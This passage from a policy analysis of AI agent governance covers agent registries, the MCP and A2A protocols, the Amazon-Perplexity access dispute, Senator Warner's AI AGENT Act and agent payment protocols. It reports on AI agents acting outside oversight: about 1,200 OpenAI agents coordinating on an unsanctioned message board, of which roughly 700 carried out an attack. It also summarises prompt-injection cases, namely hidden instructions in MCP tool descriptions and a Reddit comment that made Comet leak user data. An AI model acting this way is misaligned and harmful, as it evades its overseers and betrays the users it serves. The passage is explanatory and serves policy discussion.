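5. The supplier sues the principal, which may reply that someone hijacked its agent. The profile shows what the principal had authorised and whose AI model the agent used, which helps the supplier decide whether to sue the developer as well.

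The court stage alone could take weeks. That delay is acceptable for compensation, but only immediate suspension could stop an agent that is still copying files. The chain also fails if the registry accepted a false name.

### Copies, agents without principals and foreign registries

An operator can make a thousand copies of an agent in seconds. If they all hold the same key, the registry can't be used to identify which copy caused damage. This matters little for compensation, because every copy can be traced to the same operator, but it matters more for spending limits. Ten copies with a limit of €900 each can spend €9,000 unless someone keeps a running total. If one of the ten causes damage, suspending their shared identifier also stops the other nine.

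Hadfield and colleagues want the system to record an agent's genealogy. To do this, a registered agent could issue its copies short-lived credentials that name it as the original. A copy that exists for 20 milliseconds would then not have to contact the registry. Because the credentials would expire quickly, a thief could also do less with a stolen copy. NIST recommends credentials of this kind for agents.

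An agent with no principal can't register honestly. Hadfield and colleagues worry about AI systems that run themselves on poorly monitored servers, and a registry would keep such systems away only from businesses that require an identifier. An agent with money could also pay a stranger to register it. A legislature could make that stranger liable for whatever the agent does, much as some places fine a car's owner for speeding regardless of who was driving.

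Some governments may create a new kind of legal person that the registry could name. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress was considering a type of company that people would own but only agents would operate, and that Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. A victim could sue such a company, but it might have no money to pay damages, so compulsory insurance would help more than registration.

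The supplier can check a foreign registry's signature as easily as a domestic one's, but courts in its own country may have no power over the foreign escrow. It also can't easily tell how carefully the foreign registry checks its registrants. Some countries attract shipowners by asking little of them, and a country could attract agents the same way.

Registries could agree to honour court orders from each other's countries and to inspect each other's identity checks. But accepting foreign orders automatically would be dangerous, because a government might use one to identify a critic.

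### What governments have started

Estonia has gone furthest towards a state register of agents. In June 2026 its prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for "AI ID codes" that would let AI act for people and organisations within clear limits, according to the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that Estonia intends only to extend its existing system of digital identity and delegated authority to agents, correcting the headlines about legal rights for bots that followed the plan.

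The plan has since shrunk. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the first version will let each individual register one agent and will exclude companies, so a business like the workshop could not use it. Experts have warned that the plan could create security risks and miss its own goals. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026 (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). Starting small is sensible for an untested system, but with a limit of one agent per person, Estonia will learn little about how to handle copies of an agent.

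Estonia's state information systems agency (RIA) is also working on a way for people to authorise agents to apply for permits and submit documents to public bodies, according to its *Reason Reserve / Aruait*. This may be more useful than the code because it covers authorisation as well as attribution.

The European Union is building digital identity wallets that agents could use without a register of their own. The 2024 law that made browsers accept certain certificates also requires every member state to offer a wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official credentials and lets its owner show only the parts a business needs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate wallet for businesses, which could hold proof of who may act for a company. This is close to the proof the supplier wants from the workshop. The manager could use such a wallet to sign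 a delegation token, and the supplier could trace the authority back to an official company record in another member state.

Asian governments already run some of the necessary parts, although they designed them for people. Singapore's Corppass lets a company's administrator decide which employees may use which government services on its behalf. Adding agents to Corppass looks much easier than starting a new registry. India's Aadhaar, the world's largest government ID scheme, has used something close to pairwise identifiers since 2018. Many organisations that check a person's Aadhaar number receive a token instead, and each organisation gets a different one. Two companies can't match their customers by comparing tokens, though the agency that issues them can.

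The United States is working mostly on agents inside organisations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asked for comments on a NIST project to show how businesses could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents. It left agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so the project does not yet cover the workshop's order. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By mid-November NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had published a summary of the responses, but its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described the project as only a possibility. The page now uses "SI", for superintelligence, in place of "AI".

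In August 2026 Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said that agents may need digital birth certificates. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) shows that he was discussing the government's own networks, where agencies have no common identity system for agents. He was not calling for a public registry. His office planned to begin testing tools that autumn.

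### The fear of surveillance

A person may show a passport a few times a year, but an agent could show its identifier hundreds of times a day. If each supplier, clinic and newspaper asks the registry to confirm the identifier, the registry's log becomes a detailed record of the principal's daily life. Pairwise identifiers don't prevent this, because they hide the pattern from suppliers but not from the registry.

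The worry is greatest when the state runs the registry. Estonia wants its codes partly to track decisions made by AI systems, according to *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (Aldane, 2026). Daily Baltic reports that authorities could check whom an agent acts for. Ordinary government sign-in services already raise similar fears. *America.gov launches with privacy pledge as Login.gov code raises tracking questions* (Kimery, October 2026) reported concerns about a persistent browser identifier in the US government's login system.

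Private registries reduce this danger only partly, because a government can usually demand a company's records, though the company can contest the demand in court. The escrow in Hadfield and colleagues' design offers similar protection, but only where courts are independent. It would do little for a journalist in a country whose judges approve every police request. A foreign registry would protect that journalist better, but it would also better protect fraudsters.

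*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early paper on agent identifiers, monitoring and activity logs, points out that each can be more or less intrusive. The best protection is probably to avoid creating the log. South and colleagues describe *verifiable credentials*, signed statements that an agent carries and can show in part. The agent could prove that a registered company stands behind it without naming the company, and the supplier could check the signature without contacting the registry. The registry would publish a list of withdrawn credentials for suppliers to download. But a suspended agent could keep trading with a supplier until that supplier downloaded the next list, so a bank might still prefer to ask the registry each time.

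Legal limits help too. In 2018 India's Supreme Court cut how long the Aadhaar authority could keep records of identity checks, from five years to six months. The European wallet law bars wallet providers from collecting more data on how people use their wallets than the service needs.

### Who should run the registry

A state, several competing companies or a consortium could run the registry, and each would have different weaknesses.

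| | State registry | Competing private registries | Consortium registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Potentially everyone with an official ID at home, but few people abroad | Anyone who pays, in any country, if suppliers accept many registries | Members' customers, and others if members agree |
| Privacy | The state holds the records already | The state has to demand them, but the company may want to exploit them | Members may learn about each other's customers unless a separate operator holds the records |
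| Incentive to check registrants | No fee to lose by refusing, but little to lose by being careless | A fee for each registration, and a loss only if suppliers stop accepting its identifiers | Reluctance to offend members, unless those who suffer the losses also vote |

State registries have the best access to official records, but that doesn't guarantee careful checks. Britain's company register accepted directors' names for decades without verifying them. A businessman listed Vince Cable, then the business secretary, as a director of a new company to show how easy it was, and a court fined him for it in 2018. The register gained stronger powers to reject suspicious filings only in 2024 and began compulsory identity checks for directors in November 2025. Its staff had little reason to press for checks earlier because the fraud mostly hurt other people.

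Competing private registries would probably innovate faster and could work across borders. *Agent Identity Registry* (Drake, 2026) proposes a federation of such registries, though the IETF has not endorsed the draft. With competing registries, principals might choose the one with the weakest checks. Browser makers keep certificate authorities careful by threatening to reject their certificates. A bank or large platform could similarly refuse identifiers from registries with a bad record, though a small supplier can't judge registries this way.

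A consortium could agree on one standard and spread the cost, but the caller-ID system shows how reluctant an industry body can be to confront the companies that fund it. A consortium of AI developers would have the same problem. Giving banks and suppliers a large share of the votes would make it stricter, because they lose money when a registry vouches for a fraudster.

Splitting the work would avoid the worst of these weaknesses. Governments would confirm official IDs and company records, competing registries would issue identifiers, and a separate escrow would hold the names behind them. Someone would still have to check the registries, and the cheapest way may be for a public supervisor to regularly send each one applications from invented companies and publish how many it approved.

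## Communication: who sets the protocols and who may connect

Once the supplier knows who vouches for the workshop's agent, the two need a common format for their messages, and the supplier has to be willing to deal with agents. Companies have largely settled the format among themselves, but the unresolved dispute over who may connect has reached a federal court and the US Senate.

### What MCP and A2A do

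The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, such as a supplier's catalogue. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects an agent to another agent. Suppose the gearbox supplier offers its catalogue over MCP, and a freight company takes bookings over A2A. The order could then go like this:

1. The workshop's agent connects to the supplier's MCP server, the program that answers such requests, and asks what tools it offers.
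2. The server returns two, one for searching the catalogue and one for placing an order. Each comes with a description in ordinary language and a list of the details it needs.
3. The agent calls the search tool with the gear ratio and shaft diameter. The server returns one gearbox, in stock at €790.
4. The agent calls the ordering tool and gets back an order number.
5. The agent fetches the freight company's "agent card", a file that describes what the company's own agent can do and how to reach it. It then asks that agent to deliver the gearbox by Friday.
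6. The freight agent opens a task and marks it as needing more information, because it doesn't know when the supplier's loading bay closes. After the workshop's agent answers, it marks the task complete and returns a booking.

In the MCP half, the workshop's agent makes all the decisions and the supplier's server only carries out calls. In the A2A half, the freight agent also makes decisions, and the freight company does not have to reveal how. The protocols overlap somewhat, since a company can put its own agent behind an MCP tool.

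Neither protocol ensures that the other party is honest. An agent reads the tool descriptions before it chooses a tool, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them. Authorisation is also difficult. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, explains that developers normally register an application with a service before using OAuth, which gives the service some reason to trust the application. But MCP connects programs that may never have dealt with each other, and attackers can exploit this to trick users into granting access. MCP's maintainers have been working on a remedy in which a program publishes its details at a web address it controls, much as operators publish their keys under Web Bot Auth.

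### From one company to a foundation

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and let anyone use it for free. Each agent and service has to support the protocol only once, so ten agents and a thousand services need 1,010 implementations instead of up to 10,000 separate connections, each with its own code. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft followed that spring.

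In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF). The AAIF is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit trade association that hosts much of the world's open-source software. At the same time, the payments company Block donated goose, an open-source agent, and OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a software project.

Google handed over A2A much sooner. It announced the protocol in April 2025 with more than fifty partner companies and transferred it to the Linux Foundation in June, before the AAIF existed. IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A that August.

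Anthropic and Google sell AI models, and a model is worth more to customers if it can reach more services. Each company therefore had reason to build a protocol without charging for it, like the developer in the database example, who gains enough to pay the whole cost alone. But rivals hesitate to depend on a protocol that a competitor could change to suit itself, and giving up ownership can reassure them.

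Nalley credits the foundation's neutrality for an early success, MCP Apps. This extension, launched in January 2026, lets a tool put a form or chart into a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic developed it together, partly from OpenAI's earlier work, and ChatGPT and Claude both support it. The foundation probably helped, though OpenAI had already been using Anthropic's protocol for nine months when the foundation opened.

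### Who controls the Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is a consortium in which votes depend heavily on money. Its membership page lists four tiers. The dues below are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Tier | Dues | Formal power |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000, with eight places and none free | A board seat for each member |
| Gold | $200,000 | An elected board seat that Gold members share |
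| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | The right to nominate people to committees |
| Associate | Free to approved non-profits, universities and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

The packaging workshop could join as a Silver member for $10,000, including the cost of joining the Linux Foundation. The eight founding Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

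The Agentic AI Foundation's membership reached 146 in February 2026, when 97 companies joined at once (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and 190 by May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026). The newcomers included Huawei, JPMorgan Chase, Stripe, Mistral and Verisign.

This growth did little to spread power. The 22 companies that joined as Gold members in February and May owe $4.4 million in dues at the rates above, while the eight Platinum members owe $2.8 million. Yet all the Gold members share one seat, which Zhong Wu of Shopify took in January.

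The board sets the foundation's strategy. An earlier version of the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page also offered Platinum members influence over the foundation's budget and over which new projects it accepts. A Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. The board has also created seven working groups, on subjects such as identity and trust, agentic commerce, and security and privacy.

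None of these bodies writes MCP. When Anthropic gave the protocol away, it left the developers' existing rules in place. Under those rules, maintainers take part as individuals and no company has a reserved seat, so a company could not buy a change to MCP by paying $350,000. Anyone can propose a change, a small group of core maintainers decides on it, and the lead maintainers can veto the decision. At the time of the transfer, the lead maintainers were the two engineers who had created MCP at Anthropic, so the company gave up less control than the word "donation" suggests.

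Critics can object that the people who will live with these standards have little say in them. Consumer Reports, which tests products for American shoppers, joined as an Associate and so has no vote. All eight guaranteed board seats went to American companies. Defenders can answer that the working groups are open to members at every level and that anyone can watch the Technical Committee's meetings, which the foundation records. The protocol's licence also lets critics copy it and develop their own version, but that is a weak threat once thousands of suppliers use the original.

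The voting rules matter little for a message format, because every member wants messages to arrive intact. But a rule on identity or commerce that is convenient for AI companies could leave a supplier to pay for a fraudulent order, so the voting rules matter more there. The foundation would be easier to trust on those subjects if merchants and consumer groups had guaranteed seats too.

In late 2026 Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft formed a new consortium to make AI agents work together, according to iTnews' *Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft to make AI agents interoperable*. How much such a group could help the workshop depends on which data the workshop can move to a new agent. Its past instructions and preferences would be useful and are fairly easy to export. Its record of 200 purchases is worth more, but a platform has little reason to share data that locks the workshop in.

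### Governments as members and conveners

The U.S. Army, the government of New South Wales and two American national laboratories, Sandia and Pacific Northwest, joined the AAIF as Associates in the spring of 2026. As an Associate, the U.S. Army has less formal say in the foundation than a start-up with ten employees that pays for Silver membership. It can still exert influence as a large buyer, because companies that want its contracts will listen to what it needs.

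The US government has a more active role through NIST, the federal standards agency. In February 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards (including in international bodies), encourages open-source protocols, and researches the security and identity of agents. In all three areas, NIST brings people together and publishes advice that companies are free to ignore. This work can be slow. The identity project that NIST proposed in February was still only a possibility in mid-November.

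This modest role as convener has advantages. Because NIST endorses no single design, it can't back the wrong one, as the US government did with OSI. Anyone can also submit comments to NIST without paying dues, so a small supplier can at least put an objection on the record.

But a convener can do little when companies want different things. Anthropic and OpenAI both gained from a common message format, so they needed little persuading. A shop that wants to keep agents out gains nothing by agreeing to let them in, so consultation is unlikely to persuade it.

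### An open protocol behind a closed door

Anyone may use an open protocol, but other users don't have to accept their connections. A business can set up a mail server that follows every published standard, and Gmail can still reject its messages as spam. Similarly, a shop could run an MCP server and accept only agents from companies it has a contract with.

The best-known dispute over access for agents is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025. It alleged that the assistant was disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser when it entered customers' accounts, and that Perplexity got round Amazon's block within a day. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and that Amazon mainly wanted people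 to keep seeing its advertisements.

In March 2026 the judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the parts of Amazon that require a password. She found strong evidence that it had entered them with customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court temporarily suspended her order later that month.

Her reasoning follows a 2016 ruling by the same appeals court against Power Ventures, a company that kept logging in to Facebook with users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. The court compared the company to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and then walks into the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out even though the friend agreed to lend the key.

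If that reasoning holds, a delegation token from the workshop's manager is not enough to give the agent access to a platform. The token proves that the workshop agreed, but the platform must also consent.

The protocols made no difference to this dispute. Comet reached Amazon over the ordinary web, which is already an open standard. Amazon also helps to govern MCP, and David Nalley, who became chair of the AAIF's board in February 2026, works for Amazon Web Services. This is consistent with Amazon's position in the dispute, because supporting a common format never committed its shop to serving every agent that uses it. The success of MCP is therefore poor evidence that agents will be able to go where their users want.

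Amazon's motives are mixed. It has its own shopping assistant, and it earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay for prominent places in search results. An agent that chooses products only by price and delivery time makes those places less valuable. In early 2026 Amazon faced a similar complaint itself, from small retailers who said its "Buy for Me" tool offered their products to shoppers without asking the retailers.

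Amazon's security worries are still real. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that hidden text in a Reddit comment could make Comet's assistant reveal its user's email address and a login code. An assistant with that weakness is a danger to the customer when it is logged in to an account with a stored bank card, and Amazon might have to deal with the refund.

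#### Filters in front of websites

Many websites rely largely on a company such as Cloudflare to decide which automated visitors to admit. Cloudflare says that about a fifth of all websites use its network, so a change to one of its settings can affect millions of sites at once. In July 2025, for example, it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, although the owners could choose to let them in.

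Cloudflare also has to decide what counts as a crawler. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to copy pages from sites that had barred them, and took the company off its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that it had fetched pages only to answer questions its users had just asked, and that Cloudflare had confused another company's traffic with its own. Fetching pages for users is hard for any filter to classify, because a program that reads one page at a person's request behaves like a browser, but looks much like a crawler to the site, which gets no human visitor and sells no advertising.

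Cloudflare runs the filter, sells tools that let websites charge crawlers, employs a co-author of Web Bot Auth and has a seat on the AAIF's board. Website owners have some protection if Cloudflare abuses this position, because Akamai and Fastly sell similar services and a shop that loses orders to an overly strict filter can switch. The workshop cannot switch, since the supplier picks the filter. If the filter wrongly blocks the workshop's agent, the supplier may never learn that it lost a sale, so neither complains.

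### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, wants to give people a legal right to bring their own agent to large platforms. He published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists him as the only sponsor and shows the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

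According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill as introduced has four main parts. Users could delegate their access to an agent, platforms would have to let registered agents work with their services, agents would owe their users duties of loyalty and care, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would keep a register of agent providers. The June draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), has the same four parts and sets out how each would work.

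#### Who would have to open up, and to whom

The draft applies to consumer services with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. The kinds it names include social media, online shopping, personal finance and AI services. Amazon would clearly qualify. ChatGPT probably would too, so OpenAI might have to let other companies' agents manage its users' accounts. The gearbox supplier is far too small to qualify and could go on refusing agents. Cloudflare would probably be exempt because its customers are websites rather than consumers, though a large platform could hardly use its filter as an excuse for refusing agents.

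The draft calls an agent covered by the new right a "custodial user agent". The user must have expressly authorised it to act in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Its provider must register with the FTC before the agent uses a platform's interface. The definition of a provider includes people who run an agent only for themselves, so a hobbyist with a home-made shopping agent would have to register just as Google would.

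Registration could start with the provider's own statement that it complies. The FTC or a private certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate it. The draft leaves unclear whether the agent could use platforms in the meantime. If it could, the register would at first consist mostly of unverified statements, but if it couldn't, a new company might wait six months for its first customer. Senator Mark Warner's office wants the register to keep out malicious programs that pose as helpful ones. Its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* cites the app from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which collected Facebook users' data under the guise of a personality quiz.

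#### When a platform could say no

Under the draft, a platform could refuse an agent whose provider has not registered, one that "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", or one whose user has withdrawn permission. Without waiting for repeated fraud, it could also shut out any agent that fails its privacy and security standards, as long as those standards are reasonably necessary to deal with a threat.

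Each refusal under those standards would start a procedure:

1. The platform sends the FTC a report on its reasons, and a version of the report without private data becomes public.
2. It also tells the agent's provider why the agent failed.
3. The provider gets 14 days to fix the problem, and the platform may keep the agent out until it does.
4. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may order the platform to admit the agent if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence did not support it.

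If someone hijacked the workshop's agent on a large marketplace, the marketplace could therefore block it at once and argue later. This order is right for security, but it is harder on an honest provider because the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide an appeal. A small company could run out of money while its agent was locked out.

Platforms could also charge for heavy use. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour. Fees would have to be proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of serving the agent, and a provider could ask the FTC to review them. A platform could not change its interface to undermine rival agents, and if it connected its own agent, it would have to offer competitors an equivalent connection.

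#### Which task goes to whom

The draft divides the six tasks of provision as follows.

| What the June draft provides for | Task | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| An interface that agents can use on the same terms as a user | Build, own and run | The platform |
| The cost of access | Pay | The platform for ordinary use, agent providers for heavy use |
| Duties to the user that no contract can waive | Set rules | Congress |
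| Ways to verify an agent's requests and withdraw permission | Set rules | The FTC |
| Privacy and security standards for entry | Set rules | The platform, which has to file them with the FTC |
| Technical protocols | Set rules | NIST, by picking open protocols or writing model standards where none exist |
| The register of agent providers | Run | The FTC |
| Regular checks on agents | Supervise | Private certifiers that the FTC recognises |
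| Appeals, removal from the register and penalties | Supervise | The FTC |

The platforms would keep most of the practical work and the government would take over most of the rule-making and supervision, an arrangement similar to the British car test.

The private certifiers are a weak point. An agent with a certificate would be presumed to comply with its duties, and an opponent would have to rebut that presumption. The draft bars the FTC from recognising a certifier that any single provider or platform owns, controls or supplies with most of its income. But a certifier that earned a tenth of its income from each of ten agent providers would pass, and it would have the same reason to be lenient that TRUSTe had.

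NIST would have 180 days to find suitable protocols for messaging, shopping, personal finance and other services, and for proof of delegation. The draft defines an open protocol as one free of licence fees and patent restrictions, so MCP and A2A would be natural candidates. It does not expressly require platforms to use the protocols NIST picks, although the FTC might add that requirement in its regulations. Awkwardly, platforms would have to publish documentation for their interfaces within 120 days, two months before NIST has to name the protocols those interfaces might use.

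Another clause, which bears directly on A2A, would bar an agent from passing its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. The second agent would owe the user the same duties as the first. If the workshop's agent bought a gearbox on a covered marketplace, the manager would have to explicitly approve letting the freight company's agent change the delivery address there. This would make long chains of agents safer but slower.

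The bill might not help Perplexity. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it does not deal with an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user, which is how Perplexity's Comet works. The bill instead provides a separate "door" for agents, where the platform can recognise them, apply special security rules and cut them off. Perplexity would have to redesign its assistant to use that door.

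### The case for mandated access

Warner's argument is mainly about competition. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) predicts that the bill would let start-ups compete "on equal terms with the biggest tech companies". Spelled out, the case for forcing platforms to admit agents rests on these premises:

1. Agents will make a growing share of decisions about what people buy and see.
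2. Large platforms can shut out independent agents and have reason to.
3. Users cannot easily punish a platform for this by leaving it.
4. An independent agent would serve its user better than the platform's own agent.
5. A regulator can distinguish a real security problem from an excuse.
6. The benefits of competition outweigh the added risk of attack.

Agents probably still account for about 1% of page requests or less, so the prediction that their influence will grow is unconfirmed. It is reasonable, though, and waiting for certainty would run into Collingridge's problem, because by then platforms would have built their businesses around their own agents. The Amazon case is good evidence that platforms can and will exclude rivals.

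Some platforms are harder to leave than others. A person who quits a social network loses contact with friends who stay, much as a telephone customer did when Bell refused to connect with its competitors. A shopper can have accounts at five shops and send an agent to whichever one accepts it. The case for a mandate is therefore stronger for social networks and messaging than for shops, although shopping gets most of the attention. The draft applies the same threshold of 50 million users to all of them.

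In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Goodman (2026) sympathises with the draft bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet make agents as loyal as it requires. The bill requires an agent to keep records of its actions, but Goodman argues that nobody can yet reliably explain why an agent acted as it did. When several agents deal with each other, it may be impossible to tell which one caused a bad result.

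An agent also has to guess what its user wants. People care about price, quality, status, ethics and appearance, and they rarely write all this down. If the workshop's agent picks a more expensive gearbox, it may have guessed that the manager values reliability, or its provider may have had a deal with the manufacturer. Goodman expects it to be hard to tell an honest mistake from self-dealing. Warner's office suggests that providers could earn commissions through affiliate links as long as they still put the user first, which would make this problem a little worse. With a flat subscription, the provider would have less reason to cheat and the regulator would have less to investigate.

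Goodman does not think these gaps are fatal, because a law can push companies to develop methods that don't exist yet if capable institutions back it. But she also has doubts about the FTC. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies, which leaves the FTC more exposed to political pressure. An FTC that decides which agents may operate could favour a president's friends or punish a company that had annoyed him. Requiring the FTC to publish its reasons for every removal from the register, and allowing a quick appeal to a court, would reduce this danger.

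Even an independent regulator would find it hard to judge platforms' excuses. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to work with other companies' products, but Goodman notes that the law has been hard to enforce against Apple and Meta. The FCC had more success when it set standards for telephone equipment, but Amazon's objections would be harder to test than AT&T's were, because agents change with each update.

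The extra risk of attack is the best argument against the bill. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks how much mandatory access would add to what a platform has to defend. Every interface that lets an agent change an account or place an order gives attackers another way to try to do the same. The firm also points out that the bill does not specify who pays when an agent with valid permission does something its user never wanted. A user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" could end up with a far more expensive room than they intended, and the user, the hotel, the platform and the agent's provider might all refuse to bear the cost. The draft only calls for a group of government agencies to develop proposals for preventing such harm to businesses and the government.

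The events at Hugging Face in July 2026 show that agents can get around official channels. According to an investigation by the research organisation METR, cited by Davis Wright Tremaine, more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 carried out the attack. A registry would not have stopped them, because they never asked anyone for access. This weakens the claim that registration makes platforms safe, but it does little to support keeping registered agents out.

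The platforms' argument also omits a risk they already face. People now send agents to websites, often with their own passwords and through ordinary browsers, where the site can't tell the agent from the customer. With a separate interface for agents, a platform could identify who is responsible for each agent, check that it stays within a set limit, and shut it off without locking the customer's account. Agents that would come anyway would probably pose less of a security risk this way, but a legal right to connect would also attract many new agents, and their effect on security would depend on how well platforms build the interface.

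A narrower law could provide much of the benefit with less risk. At first it could cover only social networks and messaging services, which users find hardest to leave, and only tasks that are easy to undo, such as reading messages, exporting data and changing settings. Congress could add purchases once it had decided who pays for mistaken ones.

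## Payment: card networks, new protocols and public systems

If the supplier lets the workshop's agent in and quotes €790 for the gearbox, three things have to happen. The two sides agree on what the workshop is buying and at what price, the agent proves that the manager allowed the purchase, and money moves from one account to another. A person at a checkout page does all three in a minute and hardly notices that they are separate steps. Companies have written separate protocols for each step when an agent is the one buying.

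| Step | Protocol or system | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the order | Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and the payments company Stripe |
| | Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and Shopify, which launched it in January 2026 |
| Proving authorisation | Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, to which Google gave it |
| Moving the money | x402 | The x402 Foundation, to which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase gave it |
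| | Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain company |
| | Card networks | Visa, Mastercard and others, each a company with shareholders |

According to 황 (2026), in *[크립토24] 에이전트가 결제하는 시대, 승부는 표준에서 갈린다*, asking which standard will win is only half the right question, because protocols in different rows can work together. UCP leaves authorisation to AP2, and AP2 has an extension for x402. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* requires a shop that uses UCP with AP2 to refuse any order without a signed permission. ACP competes with UCP, and x402 competes with the other ways of moving money. Google and Stripe are each involved in two of the protocols and both belong to the x402 Foundation's top tier, so neither has much to lose whichever protocols win.

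The x402 Foundation opened on 14 July 2026 with 40 members, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts it. The foundation governs a possible substitute for card networks, and its 17 top-tier members include Visa, Mastercard and American Express.

The card companies have a stronger position in AP2. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group that is turning it into a standard, according to the FIDO Alliance, which is best known for passkeys. AP2 supports cards first, and its developers list instant bank transfers, such as Brazil's Pix and India's UPI, as future additions. That order may simply reflect how most Americans pay online, but a central bank that wanted equal treatment for its own system would have to argue its case in a group that its competitors chair.

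### How AP2 records consent

The simplest case is a manager who looks at the final order and approves it, much as at an ordinary checkout. The harder one is a manager who sets limits and goes home. AP2's *Flow Examples* cover both, and for the gearbox the second would go like this:

1. The agent drafts two permissions, called open mandates. One describes what it may buy, and the other how much it may spend and from which account.
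2. A "trusted surface" shows these limits to the manager, checks who the manager is, for example by fingerprint, and signs them. This screen has to run on ordinary code, because an AI model could misdescribe what the manager is approving. The signed mandates name the agent's public key, so nobody can use them without the matching secret key.
3. The manager leaves. The agent picks a gearbox, and the supplier sends a signed statement of the item and price.
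4. The agent writes two closed mandates for that exact order and signs them with its own key. A digital fingerprint of the supplier's statement ties them to it.
5. The workshop's bank, or whoever holds its payment details, checks the payment mandates against the manager's limits and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The supplier checks the order against its own offer and the manager's limits, then passes the token to its payment processor, which checks that the token belongs to this order.
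7. The processor and the supplier each return a signed receipt.

The supplier never needs to see the manager's whole budget, which is useful when the agent is haggling.

The forty-gearbox attack is a good test of this design. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected. A hijacked agent can ignore the rule, but all forty requests would go to the same bank, which could notice the repeated mandate even though each supplier saw only one order. The protection therefore depends on the bank tracking how often a mandate is used, and would fail if the agent could draw on accounts at several banks that did not share their records.

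AP2 produces evidence for use in disputes, but resolving them is outside the scope of its specification, as is passing a mandate from one agent to another.

### How x402 settles a request

AP2 assumes an order worth a signature and perhaps a dispute. Agents also buy very small things. Before it orders, the workshop's agent might pay 32 cents for one look at a database of gear dimensions. x402 uses a response code, 402, that the web's designers set aside for "Payment Required" and hardly anyone used. According to Coinbase's *How x402 works*, the exchange runs as follows:

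1. The agent asks the database for a record.
2. The server answers that payment is required, and gives the price, the recipient and the kinds of payment it accepts.
3. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server asks a *facilitator*, a company that handles the blockchain for it, to check the payment.
5. If the payment is valid, the server looks up the record.
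6. The facilitator settles the payment, and the server sends the record.

The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare's developer documentation. It only checks and submits what the agent has already signed. The money is nearly always USDC, a stablecoin (a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar) issued by the company Circle. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, found that USDC made up 99.6% of the value that known facilitators had settled since May 2025.

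MPP does a similar job but also supports payments that don't use a blockchain. Dune's *Agentic Payments* describes a version for repeated purchases in which the buyer puts money in escrow, the seller meters usage privately, and the blockchain records only the settlements.

### What a 32-cent payment costs

When the x402 Foundation opened, the protocol's website reported about 75 million payments worth $24 million over 30 days, an average of 32 cents. 황, who works for a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, argues that cards cannot serve this market because the fixed part of the fee exceeds the price. At Stripe's standard American rate for online card payments, 2.9% plus 30 cents, the fixed part is slightly less than the average payment, but the total fee would take about 31 of the 32 cents.

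| Way of paying | Cost on 32 cents | Cost on $900 |
|---|---|---|
| Card, at 2.9% plus 30 cents | 30.9 cents (97%) | $26.40 (2.9%) |
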